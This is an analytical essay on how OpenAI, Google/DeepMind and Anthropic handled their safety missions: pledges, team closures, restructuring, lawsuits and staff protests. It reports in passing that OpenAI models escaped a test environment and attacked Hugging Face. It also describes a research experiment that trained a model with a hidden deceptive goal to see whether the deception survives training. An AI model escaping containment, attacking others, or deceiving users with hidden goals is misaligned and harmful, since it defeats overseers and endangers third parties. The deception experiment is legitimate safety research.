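When the board dismissed Altman, employees were waiting to sell some of their shares to investors led by the firm Thrive Capital, at an agreed valuation of $80 billion. An employee whose stake had been worth $1 million earlier that year could expect roughly $2.8 million for it. The dismissal put the sale in doubt, but Altman's return allowed it to go through at the agreed valuation. On the financial reading of the letter, staff threatened to leave because the board was about to cost many of them a lot of money, and they risked little financially because Microsoft had promised to match their pay.

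The other reading is that the employees were defending their idea of the company. Their letter said the board had undermined "our mission and company" and had given no evidence for its accusations. They were especially indignant that directors had told managers that destroying the company "would be consistent with the mission". That remark is defensible under the Charter, which puts humanity's interests before the firm's, but it seems to have sounded absurd to most employees, because they thought of OpenAI as the people building AGI and could not see how the mission would survive if those people scattered.

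It is hard to tell whether employees signed the letter for money or out of loyalty to an idea of the company, because more than nine in ten signed and there are few non-signers to compare them with. With more non-signers, one could check whether employees with large stakes signed more often than those who had just joined, which would suggest money, or whether length of service or closeness to Altman mattered more, which would suggest loyalty. Some people probably signed only because refusing would have been conspicuous once most of their team had signed.

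Even the more flattering reading implies that OpenAI's identity had changed. Every employee had agreed in writing to put the Charter ahead of their stake, yet most were prepared to move to Microsoft, which had no Charter and no nonprofit board, if their colleagues and leaders came too. Control by a charity was evidently not central to how they saw themselves. But the directors never showed why the mission required the dismissal, and an employee who took the Charter seriously could reasonably have refused to act on the directors' word.

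Even the people involved probably found it hard to separate their financial interest in OpenAI from their idea of what the company was for. The shares were valuable because OpenAI was ahead of its competitors, and being ahead was part of its mission under the Charter.

### A fifth of the computing

In July 2023, four months before the crisis, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems far more intelligent than themselves. It said it would devote 20% of "the compute we've secured to date" to this work over four years, a promise that seemed unusually easy to check.

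OpenAI promised Superalignment 20% of the computing it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years, which is narrower than the "20% of computing" in most headlines. If OpenAI had secured 1,000 units by then, the promise would come to 200 units, or 50 a year. If OpenAI used 500 units in the first year and doubled its use every year, it would use 7,500 over the four years, and Superalignment's 200 would be less than 3% of that. In the first year, though, Superalignment's 50 units would be a tenth of OpenAI's use.

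In May 2024 Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team had never received the promised resources, citing people familiar with its work. Quartz's summary of his report added that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused the team's requests for graphics processors, and that its allocation never came close to 20%. OpenAI did not immediately answer a request for comment. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later put the share at about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. That would fall short even on the narrow reading of the promise, unless OpenAI planned to provide most of the computing in later years.

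All of these sources are anonymous, and some may be the same people. Leike put his name to a similar complaint. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities for some time, until they reached "a breaking point". Sutskever, who had resigned a few days earlier, said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial".

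Leike's statement deserves more weight than Sutskever's because he had run the work in question and was criticising a company in which departing staff usually held shares. Until that month, OpenAI's exit agreements had allowed it to cancel the vested equity of former staff who criticised it, so polite farewells from that period are weak evidence that those leaving were content. However, Leike joined Anthropic within weeks and was hardly neutral by then.

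On the available evidence, OpenAI decoupled the pledge from its practice. It did not withdraw the pledge, but its practice did not fit any reading that it could easily have defended. The pledge's four-year period runs until July 2027, however, and OpenAI could argue that safety work elsewhere in the company counts towards the total. Outsiders would need figures for each team's computing use to judge that argument.

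### Teams that closed, moved or merged

OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in the week that Leike left, ten months after creating it, and said it would integrate the work into its wider research. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of the staff working on AGI safety had left by August 2024. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems". In October OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team, which had advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for the technology.

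OpenAI created the Mission Alignment team in September 2024 to promote the mission, and disbanded it early in 2026. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* first reported that the team's seven members had moved to other teams and that its leader, Joshua Achiam, would become "chief futurist". OpenAI's explanation was that the team had been a support function that explained the mission to employees and the public, according to dev.ua's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with delivering the company's mission to the world*, which cited TechCrunch.

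If that description is right, the closure had little direct effect on technical safety, and press reports that grouped it with Superalignment were misleading. It may have mattered more for OpenAI's identity. Seven people could not have explained the mission to every newcomer, but OpenAI ended a dedicated effort to do so when dilution by hiring made that effort more useful.

In July 2026 Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left as OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice-president of research and safety. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) describes this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead.

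A dispute about OpenAI's Preparedness team followed in August. The team assessed whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and designed ways to contain them. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, a few weeks after OpenAI's own models had escaped from a test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) and *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (ETV Bharat, 2026) both quote an OpenAI spokesperson's denial: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team."

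Despite the denial, both sides describe separate leaders for subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. OpenAI adds that all of them report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The two sides disagree about whether this arrangement still amounts to a team. Constantin objects that no single team now sees the whole picture, though by OpenAI's account Jain does. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

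A reasonable argument for merging safety with research is that safety specialists who work beside the people training a model can change it early, while a separate team may only get to inspect the finished product. The argument against is that a separate team has its own budget and a head who can object without contradicting the person who sets her targets. Barkett and colleagues listed the gradual loss of independent oversight among the conditions behind past disasters. But the Superalignment team's trouble over graphics processors suggests that a separate team doesn't help much if someone else controls the resources.

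The departures of summer 2026 coincided with OpenAI's preparations to go public, but they do not prove that it was pushing safety aside to do so. Heidecke and Achiam left, as did Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams. But Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) also lists the chief revenue officer, Lightcap, and Altman's deputy, Fidji Simo. People familiar with the changes told Axios that Brockman was rebuilding the leadership to overtake Anthropic in sales to businesses, and that some of those leaving had underperformed. OpenAI also paused training and withheld a model that year, both of which were costly. Its safety arrangements have been short-lived, which is more worrying. The Superalignment team lasted ten months and the Mission Alignment team about a year and a half, so employees have repeatedly had to relearn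 who may object to a release.

### How the charity kept control and gave up most of the shares

The 2019 structure capped investors' returns and left the nonprofit in charge. By late 2024 investors would no longer accept the cap. According to Ebrahim (*In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*), they invested $6.6 billion on the condition that the money would become debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional company with uncapped shares.

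In December 2024, OpenAI published a plan to turn its for-profit company into a public benefit corporation that would issue ordinary shares. The nonprofit would receive a "significant" stake and spend the proceeds on causes such as health care, education and science, but it would no longer control the company. The plan would have separated the nonprofit's charitable work from AI development, which the founders had created the nonprofit to govern.

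Former employees, charities and Musk objected. A coalition of California nonprofits asked the state's attorney general to make OpenAI transfer all its assets to an independent charity. In February 2025 Musk and other investors offered $97.4 billion for the assets the nonprofit controlled. The board refused, but the bid made it harder for OpenAI to offer the nonprofit a small stake for giving up control.

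On 5 May 2025 OpenAI reversed the most contested part of the plan and announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. It said it had made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Altman wrote to staff, "OpenAI is not a normal company and never will be." The attorneys general accepted the final terms in October 2025.

| | 2019 structure | Plan of December 2024 | Settlement of October 2025 |
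|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the company | The nonprofit's board | No longer the nonprofit | A board that the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints |
| Limit on investors' profits | A cap on each investment | None | None |
| The nonprofit's financial claim | Profits above the caps | A "significant" stake | 26% of the shares |

Microsoft received about 27% of the new company, OpenAI Group, and employees and other investors received the rest. The Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group, and its safety and security committee, formed in May 2024 and chaired by Zico Kolter, can halt the release of a new product because of its risks. On safety and security, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission, not financial interests. This is stricter than the law for ordinary public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance the two.

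The nonprofit owns 26% of the company but chooses the whole board, which gives it more control than most majority owners exercise. Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, writes that it gave up nearly three-quarters of its control, but this confuses ownership with control. The attorneys general won good terms on control, and the nonprofit probably gave up more financially.

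As a simplified example, if the old caps had totalled $250 billion, the nonprofit would have received everything OpenAI paid its owners above that amount. On a total payout of $300 billion, it would have received $50 billion under the caps, while its 26% stake now brings it $78 billion. On a payout of $1 trillion, it would have received $750 billion under the caps and now gets $260 billion. The nonprofit therefore gains from the exchange if OpenAI pays out less than about $338 billion and loses if the total is higher, although the caps were meant for very large payouts. It also obtained a right to additional shares if their price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. OpenAI would also say that nobody would have financed a trillion-dollar company on capped terms.

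The stake also affects the Foundation's own incentives. In OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, the nonprofit reported one employee, net assets of $14 million and grants of $7.6 million. A year later its shares were worth about $130 billion. If halting a release cut the value of a $500 billion company by 5%, the Foundation would lose $6.5 billion, more than 800 times what it gave away in 2024. Its directors are supposed to ignore such losses when they make safety decisions, but they would probably sometimes think about the hospitals and research grants the money could pay for.

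The Foundation's board enforces this mission lock day to day, backed by the attorneys general. Ebrahim points out that all but one of its directors also sat on the board they were supposed to supervise. As in the Ben & Jerry's dispute over the West Bank, people could also disagree about which decisions the lock covers. The date of a release, for instance, is both a safety decision and a commercial one.

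Ebrahim would have preferred a different bargain. When the health insurer Health Net became a for-profit company in 1992, regulators made it give 80% of its equity to a foundation. The Philadelphia Inquirer, a public benefit corporation, belongs to a nonprofit institute. Both needed far less capital than OpenAI wanted, so they are weak evidence that OpenAI could have raised that money on similar terms. But the reversal of May 2025 shows that investors' demands were more flexible than OpenAI's original plan implied. They wanted shares without caps on returns, and most seem to have cared less about who appointed the board. SoftBank, a Japanese conglomerate, completed a $41 billion investment two months after the settlement.

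### "Safely" in the tax filings

American charities describe their mission every year in a public tax return, the Form 990. Ebrahim noticed that OpenAI's return for 2024, which Altman signed on 17 November 2025, no longer contained the word "safely". Gioino (2026) then compared all nine returns in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*.

| Return for | What OpenAI aims to do | Wording on safety | "Unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" |
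|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, 2017 | Advance "digital intelligence" to benefit humanity as a whole, sharing its plans openly | Help the world build "safe AI technology" | Yes |
| 2018, 2019 | The same, without the sentence on sharing | Unchanged | Yes |
| 2020 | The same, without "as a whole" | Unchanged | Yes |
| 2021 | Build general-purpose AI that benefits humanity | "Responsibly deploy safe AI technology" | Yes |
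| 2022, 2023 | Build general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity" | Also "responsibly deploy safe AI technology" | Yes |
| 2024 | Ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity | None | No |

Ebrahim concludes that OpenAI is putting profit ahead of safety. He adds that it will be hard to hold the boards to account for safety if neither the Foundation's mission nor the company's mentions it. OpenAI had explained the change before Ebrahim wrote, when it announced its restructuring. It said that it had rephrased its mission, that the new words served the same goal, and that it planned to achieve the mission "primarily by attempting to build safe AGI".

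The history of the sentence supports OpenAI to some extent. "Safely" was a recent addition that appeared in only two of the nine returns, although every return before the last referred to safe AI in some way. The new mission line repeats the headline sentence of the 2018 Charter almost word for word. OpenAI had therefore used two versions of its mission for years, and it dropped one in the return for 2024. Further down in the same return, it still wrote of AI that "safely benefits humanity". The settlement with the attorneys general, signed three weeks before the return, binds the directors on safety more firmly than any mission statement had.

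Ebrahim makes a stronger argument about the sentence's future effect. Someone who sues over a charity's conduct starts from its stated purpose, and has more to argue with if that purpose mentions safety. The settlement can partly substitute for that wording, but only the attorneys general are well placed to enforce it.

The loss of the other phrase has had less attention. OpenAI told the tax authorities every year until the return for 2023 that it was "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". That had stopped being true of the organisation as a whole in 2019, when investors acquired claims on its profits. For about five years, the phrase was a clear example of decoupling, and the shorter mission statement is at least more accurate. An outsider who looks only at a deletion like this will see a betrayal in the year the wording changed, although the practice had changed earlier.

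### A verdict about dates

Musk's lawsuit came closest to making a court decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. He asked for Altman's removal, the reversal of the 2025 restructuring, and damages. The Free Press Journal puts the damages sought at $150 billion, while SFist puts them at between $79 billion and $134 billion.

On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, nine jurors in Oakland unanimously found that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The law allowed him three years to claim a breach of charitable trust and two years to claim unjust enrichment, and he had filed in 2024. OpenAI argued that he must have known of its plans much earlier. Musk testified that he understood the full extent of the change only in 2023, and said that suspecting a wrong might happen was different from the wrong happening.

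The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its findings and dismissed the claims, including one that Microsoft had helped OpenAI to break its trust. The jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had broken that trust. According to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a legal commentary in Chinese, they had to decide first whether each claim was too late and, if it was, skip the remaining questions on the verdict form. Musk's lawyers could therefore say that OpenAI had escaped on a technicality. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, called the lawsuit "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor".

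The result shows why gradual drift from a mission is harder to challenge in court than a sudden conversion, even when the outcome is the same. OpenAI changed in stages, with a profit cap in 2019, a paid service in 2020 and larger investments after that. A donor who sues at the first stage can show little harm, but one who waits until the harm is obvious may find that the period for suing began years earlier.

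Musk immediately said he would appeal, but he could not start then because part of the case is unfinished. The day after the verdict, his lawyers asked the judge to enter a separate final judgment on the claims she had dismissed, so that he could appeal those. When Mondaq's commentary appeared several months later, she had not done so, and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. In the remaining claims, which concern competition, Musk and his company xAI argue that OpenAI and Microsoft shut out rivals through exclusive licences and computing deals, and through restrictions on OpenAI's investors. The judge has expressed doubts about this, given the "fierce competition" in AI. OpenAI has brought counterclaims, and in July the judge appointed a mediator to seek a settlement of the whole dispute.

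### Preparing to list

With the main threat to the restructuring gone for the time being, OpenAI moved towards a stock market listing. On 8 June 2026 it announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the US securities regulator. It made this public because it expected the news to leak (PYMNTS, 2026, *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever*). In August the finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that the listing would come in 2027, or sooner if growth held up (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). Brockman repeated in early November that OpenAI expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). ETV Bharat puts the possible valuation at up to $1 trillion.

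Business customers now provide most of OpenAI's revenue, up from about 30%, Brockman said in remarks reported by Ryan in *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness*. He said that a year earlier, companies had doubted whether OpenAI was serious about serving them. Relying on business customers may help with the kinds of safety they value for themselves, since a bank, for example, will pay for a system that does not leak its data or exceed its instructions.

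A stock market listing would also expose OpenAI more directly to the amoral drift that Hart and Zingales described, although the settlement blocks part of that process. A bidder who bought most of the shares still could not replace the directors, because the Foundation appoints them, so the directors have less need to chase profit to keep their seats. The staff and suppliers who defeated the board in 2023 would be as hard to replace as before, and staff could see from the share price, on the same day, how much a delayed release had cost them.

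## Google and DeepMind: an ethics board, a weapons pledge and its removal

Google had to protect an unusual identity from stock market pressure more than 20 years before OpenAI did. As the company prepared to list its shares in 2004, its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, addressed prospective investors in the *Founders' IPO Letter*. They began by stating that Google "is not a conventional company" and did not intend to become one.

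### "Don't be evil"

Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, wrote under the heading "Don't be evil" that the company would do better in the long term by doing good things for the world "even if we forgo some short term gains". They tied the motto to two specific practices, taking no payment for search results and labelling advertisements, and outsiders could check at least the labelling. The general promise was looser because it assumed that restraint would eventually benefit the company, and the founders did not say what Google would do if it didn't.

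To protect the company's character, Google's founders gave existing shareholders, chiefly themselves, ten votes per share, while the shares on sale carried one vote each. A founder with 10% of all the shares could therefore have about 53% of the votes. The founders argued that Google had "a responsibility to the world" and that this structure would help the company meet it.

The structure works well as a mission lock against the bidder in Hart and Zingales's example, who buys a company to end its restraint. But it protects the founders' control, not the motto, and the founders were free to change their minds. Page and Brin still hold about half the votes in Alphabet, Google's parent company since 2015, so pressure from dispersed shareholders doesn't easily explain Google's later decisions about weapons.

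Google staff took the motto "Don't be evil" seriously enough to use it in arguments. It had opened the company's code of conduct since 2000 and sometimes guided internal debate, according to MacSurfer's *Google erases 'Don't be evil' from code of conduct after 18 years*. In the code's preface, quoted in Fox News' *Google employees resign over controversial Pentagon contract*, Google applied the motto to "doing the right thing more generally", so an employee could invoke it against almost any decision. Alphabet left the motto out of its own code and told employees to "do the right thing" (Roberts, 2015).

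Between 21 April and 4 May 2018, Google deleted the motto "Don't be evil" from the preface to its code of conduct, where it had appeared three times. Daily Caller News Foundation's *Google Removes 'Don't Be Evil' From Code Of Conduct* reports that the motto survived in the code's last line, alongside an instruction to staff to speak up about anything they think "isn't right". In those same weeks, thousands of employees were citing the motto in protest against a military contract. The timing looks suspicious, but it doesn't prove that the protest led to the deletion.

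### A laboratory inside a company

DeepMind, a London AI laboratory founded in 2010, also tried to attach conditions to a sale. Its co-founder Demis Hassabis hoped to make powerful AI safer by gathering the best developers in a single team, according to a LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026). Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported $650 million. Like Ben & Jerry's, the laboratory had more than one suitor, and its founders used their position to obtain a promise about governance. *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014) reported both the rival suitor and the ethics board in its headline. The founders reportedly also got Google to agree not to use DeepMind's technology for military purposes.

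It is hard to say whether the ethics board ever restrained anyone. The Guardian repeatedly asked DeepMind and Google who sat on it and what it discussed, and got one answer on the record. In January 2016 Hassabis said that the board had convened and was "progressing very well", but that it was internal and its business confidential. A secret board can still stop a project, but outsiders can't tell whether the company is keeping its promise in private or not acting on it.

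DeepMind had some reason for secrecy. To let outsiders supervise its work, it had invited Elon Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman to a meeting of its safety board at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. In Mallaby's account, Hassabis believed that the two had listened to DeepMind's plans and then used them to "double-cross him" by backing OpenAI. If he was right, the meeting helped to create DeepMind's main rival.

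DeepMind's founders later sought more independence from Google. Among other things, they asked for a legal structure like those nonprofits use, because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021), which excerpts a Wall Street Journal report, says Hassabis told staff in April 2021 that the talks were over. Instead, an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work. That board had much the same weakness as the directors of Ben & Jerry's, because the owner it might need to refuse chose its members and, in this case, also employed most of them.

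The founders had little bargaining power by then. In 2014 they could have sold to another buyer, but after selling to Google they depended on it for money and computing, and Google had recently waived DeepMind's £1.1 billion debt to it.

Independent members alone would not have been enough, because a board also needs members whom the staff will accept. In 2019 Google set up a separate external board of eight people to advise on its AI work, including military uses. Piper (2019), in *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*, reported that it lasted just over a week, after a controversy over several of its members.

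In April 2023, as Google hurried to compete with ChatGPT, it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory. The combined unit had to build Gemini, Google's flagship family of models, so DeepMind became essential to a business from which it had wanted distance. The merger could still be seen as a victory for DeepMind, since its name survived and Hassabis ran the new unit.

In August 2026, Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive to become DeepMind's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, saying he wanted time for long-term strategy and science. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the new head of operations, does not have the chief executive title and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (Nolan, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, 2026). Several engineers feared that the firewall between DeepMind and its parent was breaking down, according to Nolan's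 *Google’s DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (2026). Google disputes this and says that DeepMind keeps its research autonomy.

On the same day, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left after 27 years to co-found a public benefit corporation. He told the New York Times that a team outside a public company has room to make decisions that don't purely serve its financial interests. Page and Brin had designed Google's shares to give Google the same freedom as a public company.

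### Project Maven

The US Department of Defense launched Project Maven in April 2017 to analyse drone footage with AI. The technology could also help aim drone strikes. After the news site Gizmodo revealed Google's part in the project in March 2018, employees wrote to Pichai that Google "should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel the project and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology".

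The Washington Times (2018) reported more than 3,100 signatures in early April, and the Software Ethics Casebook gives a final total of nearly 4,000. That total was about 6% of Alphabet's workforce, which Pulse's *Thousands of Google employees asked CEO Sundar Pichai to stop providing AI* put at 70,000.

The letter's signatories appealed to both Google's identity and its image, writing that the work conflicted with "Don't be evil" and would "irreparably damage" how people saw the company. They also anticipated the defence that the customer decides how to use the technology, writing that Google could not "outsource the moral responsibility" for it to third parties.

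Google's managers first defended the contract. Its cloud chief, Diane Greene, tried to reassure staff at a companywide meeting. A spokesman said that most of those who signed had done so before Google could explain itself, and the company called its work "non-offensive", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The business of war*. About a dozen employees resigned in May, according to a Gizmodo report cited in *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract* (Gray, 2018). On 1 June, Greene told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired the following year.

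A week later Pichai published Google's AI Principles, which named four kinds of application that Google would not pursue:

- technology likely to cause overall harm
- weapons, or other technology whose principal purpose is to injure people
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
- technology whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights

The weapons pledge was a far better promise than "Don't be evil" because outsiders could tell if Google broke it. It was also narrower than staff had asked for. Pichai said Google would keep working with the armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. The words "principal purpose" narrowed the pledge further, since Google could have argued that causing injury is not the main purpose of video-analysis software, including Maven's.

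Giving up Maven cost Google little directly. Greene had told staff that the contract was worth about $9 million, while Alphabet's revenue that year exceeded $136 billion, although leaked emails showed that executives hoped the work would bring in much more. A better test of Google's principles came in October 2018, when the company withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. Google said it could not be sure that the work would fit its principles, but it also lacked some of the required certifications, so it might not have won the contract anyway.

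Still, Google's conduct changed for some years in the direction its staff had demanded. Nolan (2026) writes in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that the episode made the company wary of any project for the US defence industry.

Google was not this wary of every government. In 2021, with the pledge in force, it signed a $1.2 billion cloud contract with Israel. It later reportedly worked to give the Israeli military more access to its AI tools, according to Engadget's *Google’s Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize*. On the public evidence, this seems fairer to describe as reinterpretation, though critics can call it decoupling. Google could answer that general-purpose computing is not a weapon, which fits the wording of the pledge. Either way, Google seems to have loosened its practice before it changed the pledge's text.

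### The removal of February 2025

Google deleted the list of excluded applications on 4 February 2025. Hassabis, whose laboratory had reportedly once obtained a promise against military use, explained the change in a blog post with James Manyika, a senior vice-president. They described "a global competition" for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead its development, with companies and governments working together on aims that include national security. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but doesn't name anything it will refuse to build.

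Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International condemned the removal. Human Rights Watch said it showed why voluntary principles cannot replace binding law. Employees complained on internal message boards, and that spring about 300 DeepMind staff in London sought to join the Communication Workers Union, according to the Financial Times.

There is a serious case for the change. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made many people in technology more willing to work on defence. OpenAI had dropped its blanket ban on military uses in January 2024, and by the end of that year Meta and Anthropic had also made their models available to US defence agencies. A company might reasonably conclude that refusing military work no longer kept AI out of warfare and only left the work to others.

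This argument supports narrowing the weapons clause better than it supports deleting the whole list. It gives little reason to stop excluding surveillance that violates international norms, since democracies presumably don't need such surveillance. Google itself gave competition as a reason, which counts against the company on Barkett and colleagues' test. It at least made the change openly, because readers of the new principles could see what was missing. The outcome is therefore abandonment, about six and a half years after the pledge.

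### Why protest worked once

Staff protests led Google to adopt the weapons pledge in 2018, but they did not prevent the company from removing it in 2025 or from agreeing in 2026 that the Pentagon could use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose".

| | 2018 | 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | Nearly 4,000 in a workforce of about 70,000 | About 1,000 by May 2026 in a workforce of more than 180,000 |
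| Job market | Employers competed for most engineers | Layoffs, but fierce competition for leading AI researchers |
| Means of organising | Many internal mailing lists and an internal social network | Google has shut down the network and many of the lists |
| Management's response | Defended the contract, then gave way | Said it "proudly" works with the military and kept the contract |

A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google learned from the affair to restrict internal communication, and that cost-cutting had weakened workers' position across the industry. Alphabet announced 12,000 job cuts in January 2023. In April 2024 Google dismissed at least 28 people after sit-ins against its Israeli contract, so an employee thinking of protesting in 2026 had more to fear than one in 2018. Google also told its staff less, and a DeepMind researcher said many colleagues did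 not know about the Pentagon deal because Google had never clearly announced it.

Staff turnover and growth probably mattered as well. If 10% of staff left each year while Alphabet grew from 70,000 to 180,000 people, fewer than one in five employees in early 2025 would have worked there during the Maven protests. The rest would have known the pledge as a published policy rather than something they or their colleagues had won.

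By May 2026 OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted comparable terms, so the Pentagon could easily have replaced Google. But rivals' conduct explains less than it may seem to, because other contractors, including Palantir, also continued Maven after Google left. Staff in 2018 wanted Google out of the project even if they could not stop it, and management feared losing them.

That fear should still have some influence at DeepMind, because its leading researchers are among the hardest in the industry to replace. In June 2026 Google lost Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. Engineers blamed the wider departures on poaching, poor results on coding benchmarks and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public. None of these reasons is an ethical objection, so management could respond with money and better models without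 changing its military policy.

Some employees left on principle. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned over current military contracts. *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites a BBC report that others had left or were preparing to. Such a resignation attracts attention but also removes a critic from the company.

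The Maven protest made Google change its policy but gave staff no power to hold the company to the change. Only Google could enforce the AI Principles, and it could rewrite them without consulting the people who had demanded them. A petition works only while management fears the people who signed it, so the employees would have had to stay organised for years after they had apparently won.

### From petition to union

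DeepMind's London staff have since tried to make their temporary leverage more permanent by unionising. In May 2026 the CWU and another union, Unite, asked Google to recognise them. Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise* reports 98% support in a vote of CWU members at DeepMind, though this is weaker evidence of wider support because the voters had already joined a union. They want Google to restore the 2018 pledge and stop supplying the US and Israeli militaries. They also want a right to refuse work on moral grounds and an independent ethics body, similar to the one DeepMind's founders thought they had secured 12 years earlier.

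After months of talks failed, the unions applied on 12 November to the Central Arbitration Committee, the UK body that handles disputes over union recognition, to trigger a ballot. A CWU officer said management had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise", while Google DeepMind said it had "acted in good faith from the outset" (both statements from WIRED, relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot*, 2026). The vote had not yet taken place on 1 December, when *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) put the number of staff the union would represent at 1,200.

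A recognised union would outlast any one protest, and Google could not change a collective agreement on its own, as it can a pledge on its website. However, Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026) notes that UK law limits unions' influence to matters such as working conditions. A right to refuse certain projects could plausibly count as a working condition, but a ban on selling Gemini to an army probably could not. Even if staff won that right, Google could assign the refused projects to employees elsewhere.

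## Anthropic's founding and its safety policy, 2021 to 2026

Anthropic's founders defined their company against OpenAI, much as OpenAI's founders had defined theirs against Google. Vox reported in July 2023 that all seven had worked at OpenAI, often in senior posts. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, had led the work on GPT-3. His sister Daniela Amodei, the president, had been OpenAI's vice-president for safety and policy. They founded Anthropic in 2021 as a public benefit corporation and said they wanted a company that put safety first from the start.

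### Why the founders left OpenAI

Accounts differ on how much money had to do with the split. Contrary Research cites a report that the split followed arguments about OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. It adds that many people at OpenAI feared "industrial capture", including the policy director Jack Clark and the researcher Chris Olah, who both became founders of Anthropic.

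In Amodei's account, some of the people who built GPT-2 and GPT-3 came away with two beliefs: that models would keep improving with more computing power, and that computing power alone would not give them good values. In 2024 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the group had not left OpenAI over the Microsoft deal or selling AI as such, since he had helped commercialise GPT-3 himself. He thought it was unproductive to keep arguing with someone else's vision, and better to pursue one's own with people one trusts.

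Whether Anthropic departed from its origins when it took about $400 million from Google depends on why its founders left OpenAI. It did if they left because OpenAI had taken a technology giant's money, but not if, as Amodei says, they wanted to build the same kind of models under leaders they trusted more. Amodei's account fits their conduct better, because Anthropic raised $124 million within months and began training large models. But he gave it after Anthropic had accepted billions from Google and Amazon, when the other account would have been embarrassing. Documents from 2020 would be better evidence of the founders' motives than either account.

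The New York Times reported in 2023 that many of Anthropic's early staff were effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and that took the dangers of AI seriously early on. Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, who both had ties to the movement, led the company's first two funding rounds, which raised about $700 million. For its first two years, then, Anthropic's lead investors largely shared its worries about AI, and it faced much less of the pressure that Microsoft put on OpenAI.

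Amodei has never accepted that worrying about AI means wanting to stop it. He told Big Technology in 2025 that he gets "really angry" when people call him a doomer. His father died in 2006 of an illness that then killed half of those who had it, and within four years a new treatment cured 95%. Amodei wanted AI partly because it could speed up science, so he did not found Anthropic to hold the technology back.

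### The case for building frontier models

In 2023 the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger was trying to build a version of Claude that lied. According to Vox, the model would have a public goal, such as answering helpfully, and one hidden from the user, to use the word "paperclip" as often as possible. The team would then train the model in the usual way, using people's preferences between answers, and see whether the deception survived. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, warned Hubinger not to assume that it would. If it vanished, developers might already have the tools they needed.

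Kaplan told Vox that safety research was "very, very bottlenecked" by access to frontier models. His 15 years as a theoretical physicist had left him with a low opinion of untested theory. On this view, a safety laboratory needs frontier models to experiment on and may have to build them itself.

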